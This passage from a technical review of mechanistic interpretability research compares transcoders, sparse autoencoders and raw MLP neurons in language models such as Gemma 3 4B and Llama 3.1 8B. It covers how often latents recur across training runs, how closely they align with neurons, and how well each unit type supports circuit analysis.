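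But the test is stricter than anything in a transcoder's training, because a Jacobian gives equal weight to changes in every input direction, including directions in which real inputs hardly vary. A latent can help predict the MLP's output on ordinary text and still contribute nothing to the match. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only small changes, not the larger interventions researchers make when they steer a model.

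### Repeating the training run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents from two runs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

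The overlap fell as the SAEs got wider or k increased, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Latents found in only one run had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to explain, so a good explanation doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latent. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10.

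Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using k = 64 and a cut-off of 0.7 for both recurrence and neuron alignment.

| Width | Latents that recur | Neuron-aligned latents | Both | Recurring but not neuron-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (30%) | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 (20%) | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 (13%) | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
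| 256,000 | 20,400 (8%) | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

About nine in ten neuron-aligned latents reappeared in the second run at every width. Among the others, the share fell from 9% in the narrowest transcoder to about 1% in the widest. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that widening a transcoder does not uncover many new stable latents, since even a million latents included only about as many stable ones as the layer has neurons, counting both signs of each neuron. That is true of the total, but the number of recurring latents that match no neuron (last column) grew fivefold, and in the widest transcoder they slightly outnumber those that do match one.

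The recurring latents produced 30% of these transcoders' activations at the smallest width and 14% at the largest. Neuron-aligned latents produced 25% and 13% respectively, compared with half or more in the public Gemma transcoders. The number of neuron-aligned latents and how often they fire evidently depend on how the transcoder was trained.

### How much depends on the recipe

The same paper gives counts for transcoders from the alternative codebase, and these lead to a considerably different conclusion. All three transcoders in the table have about 262,000 latents and were trained on the same layer. The last column gives the minimum number of recurring latents that are not neuron-aligned, calculated by assuming that every neuron-aligned latent recurred.

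| Recipe | Live latents | Latents that recur | Neuron-aligned | Recurring but not neuron-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, main codebase | 259,000 | 21,000 | 14,000 | at least 7,000 |
| TopK, alternative codebase | 83,000 | 28,000 | 14,000 | at least 14,000 |
| JumpReLU, alternative codebase | 202,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | at least 54,000 |

In the JumpReLU transcoder, at least four fifths of the recurring latents match no neuron. This contradicts the paper's statement that only neuron-aligned latents recur. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they have not studied these unmatched latents, which are the most obvious place to look for units that appear in a transcoder but not among the neurons.

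Comparing the latents with their random starting directions gave a similar result. In the main codebase's TopK transcoders, many latents stayed close to those directions, but the neuron-aligned ones ended up nearly perpendicular to theirs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took this as a sign that the other latents are somewhat arbitrary. But in a JumpReLU transcoder whose encoder vectors started at the same length, most live latents turned well away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Only the dead latents stayed spread over the whole range of angles.

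Short training could be part of the reason. The TopK transcoders trained on about half a billion tokens (15,000 steps of 32,768), while Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion and found that overlap rises with training. Short training can't be the whole reason, because the JumpReLU transcoders trained on slightly fewer tokens than the TopK ones.

A latent that stays near its random starting direction can also be useful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that SAEs whose decoder vectors had to stay near random directions disturbed the model's predictions about as little as ordinary SAEs did.

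### An SAE with matched settings

To test whether any of this is specific to transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two MLP-output SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, each with 262,144 latents and k = 64 but with different seeds. An SAE's encoder and decoder vectors both lie in the output space, so the researchers compared both with the neuron's output vector. They lowered the cut-off for neuron alignment to 0.5 but kept the cut-off for recurrence at 0.7.

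| | Transcoder | MLP-output SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that recur | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Cut-off for neuron alignment | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Neuron-aligned latents | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Their share of activations | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| Neuron-aligned latents that recur | 89% | 83% |
| Other latents that recur | 3.1% | 1.2% |

Only the first row is a fair comparison. A transcoder latent was about 1.6 times as likely as an SAE latent to recur in another training run, though the great majority of both did not. The rows on neuron alignment are harder to compare, because a cut-off of 0.7 would move some SAE latents out of the neuron-aligned group, and any of these that recur would then be counted with the other latents. These rows do show that some SAE latents also copy neurons, even though an SAE never receives the neurons' inputs.

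Transcoder latents recur more often across training runs, which is some evidence in their favour and, unlike an interpretability score, doesn't depend on a judge. But the result comes from one layer and one pair of runs per method, and the training recipe was developed for transcoders. The comparison also lacks an SAE trained on the MLP's input, so it can't separate the effect of predicting the MLP's output from the effect of reading its input.

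### When a latent does not come back

A latent that does not recur in another run may be noise, or it may be one of several ways to describe the same thing. Suppose one run produces three latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another produces latents along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but no latent in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other. With a cut-off of 0.7, all three latents from the first run would count as missing from the second.

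Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the others. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The decoder vectors of the unstable group occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable group, and the unstable vectors spanned much the same space from run to run.

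Removing unstable latents still harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their lower firing rates. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, against 11% for stable latents. No one has yet tested whether transcoders behave the same way. If they do, their many non-recurring latents could together cover a real region of the MLP's output without any single one being a unit of the model.

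A shared starting point can also make latents recur too easily across training runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of one SAE design to its runs sharing an initialization. The same caution applies to what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron initialization. This method starts each encoder vector along a randomly chosen neuron's input direction, with a little noise, and each decoder vector at zero. Two runs that start from the neurons will have more latents in common.

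Neuron initialization is better evidence of how far the training target determines the latents. In a transcoder with about 256,000 latents, it raised the share of encoder vectors with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and the share of decoder vectors from 12% to 93%. At k = 32, it left 20.9% of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained, compared with 19.5% for random initialization. Two very different sets of latents can therefore predict the MLP's output about equally well, and initialization largely determines which set training produces.

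### Using the neurons directly

If the most active latents are often copies of neurons, a researcher might skip the transcoder and study the neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two with the sort eval, in which a judge decides which of two units a new excerpt activates. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and ran 500 trials per setting. When the judge saw the ten excerpts that activated each unit most strongly, it did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents. When the ten examples came from each unit's whole range of activation, its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons than for latents. So neurons seem to be coherent mainly when they fire strongly, which is also when a neuron-aligned latent is most likely to fire.

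Ye and colleagues found a larger gap when they included neurons in their blind test on Gemma 2 2B. The rater saw a recognisable pattern in 27 of the transcoder's latents, compared with 14 of 50 neurons, or 18 when each token kept only its ten most active neurons. About three quarters of the difference came from surface patterns such as single words. The gap was small for broader concepts, which the rater saw in 11 transcoder latents and 8 neurons, or 9 with the ten-neuron limit. On automated interpretability, the transcoder scored 0.790 and the most active neurons scored 0.772.

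They also matched the transcoder's decoder vectors with the neurons' output vectors. Only 3.2% of latents had a cosine above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66% had none above 0.3. The 66% figure is probably too high, because the matching did not count a neuron's negative activations separately, so a latent that copied them would look unmatched. Matched latents were about as likely as unmatched ones to express a broader concept. The raters found such a concept in 16 of 50 sampled matched latents and 14 of 50 sampled unmatched ones.

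Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units it takes to explain how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". A set of units counts as a good circuit if the model still chooses correctly when every unit outside the set is held at its average activation, but no longer does when the units inside the set are held at theirs instead.

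Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE latents, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons inside the MLP. Circuits built from the neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those coordinates. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect circuit, which made neurons as good as SAE latents for this task. Arora and colleagues didn't include transcoders in the comparison.

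Arora and colleagues repeated a well-known case from work on cross-layer transcoders, in which a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and from these they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made it name the capital of another state. But the 23 neurons had to be chosen by hand, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for anyone to interpret easily.

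Neurons do less well as a sparse substitute for the whole MLP. On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons predicted the MLP's output worse than using its average did. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a matrix to correct this. The corrected neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the correction was trained partly to preserve the model's predictions and a standard transcoder is not.

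### Copying neurons or separating them

There is strong evidence that transcoder latents copy MLP neurons in the later layers of these models. When randomly initialized latents converge on the same neurons in separate runs, they reflect real structure in the MLP. But a researcher could have read those neurons off the model's weights without training anything, so the transcoder's contribution there is modest. It may keep a neuron's strong, coherent activations and drop many of the weak ones, which would explain why the copies fire less often than the neurons.

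A transcoder would add more if it could separate the meanings that a neuron mixes together. Shabalin and Piotrowski found one promising case in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. When they prompted the model to translate the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons fired, but none of them responds only to red. One also responds to words such as "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

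A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". Two of these were mixtures of neurons. The decoder vector of one had a cosine of 0.73 with the output vector of the "red" and "transparent" neuron, which rose to 0.85 when the researchers used a weighted sum of that neuron and three others. For the other latent, the cosine rose from 0.58 to 0.78. Each latent in effect combined several ambiguous neurons into one clear concept. On the same prompt, however, the latents in the public Gemma Scope 2 transcoder's circuit were all copies of neurons, and one mixed "red" and "transparent" just as the original neuron did.

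The benchmark tests on two-word phrases support the same conclusion, since transcoders had latents for many phrases that no neuron represented cleanly. Neither result shows that the model itself uses these concepts as units, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether it does.

Their study of arithmetic suggests that latents that don't closely match a neuron can still matter. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In a public transcoder for that layer, 87 latents write to the same part of the output, and removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match a neuron's output vector cut it to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers call these artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy by about 45 points more than removing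 the 63 alone, so the 24 do seem to contribute to addition when the 63 are gone.

It is also unclear whether copying the MLP's neurons helps explain the transcoders' lead over SAEs in interpretability. Scoring neuron-aligned latents separately from the rest, in a transcoder and a matched SAE, would answer this. If the transcoder led only among neuron-aligned latents, its lead would come more from the MLP's neurons than from any new units it learned.

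Shabalin and Piotrowski list several limits on their findings. They studied base models, mostly on English text, and nearly all of their evidence comes from models without separate expert MLPs. They concentrated on strong activations and ran no systematic human evaluation. They also warn that their definition of neuron alignment is not robust, because a latent that keeps part of its random starting direction can fall below the cut-off even if it follows a neuron.

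They suggest that MLP-output SAEs may be more promising than transcoders for tracing circuits, because they learn fewer copies of neurons at a lower cost. This is a conjecture, since they built no circuits from SAEs. SAEs also lack the fixed connections across an MLP that made transcoders attractive for circuit tracing.
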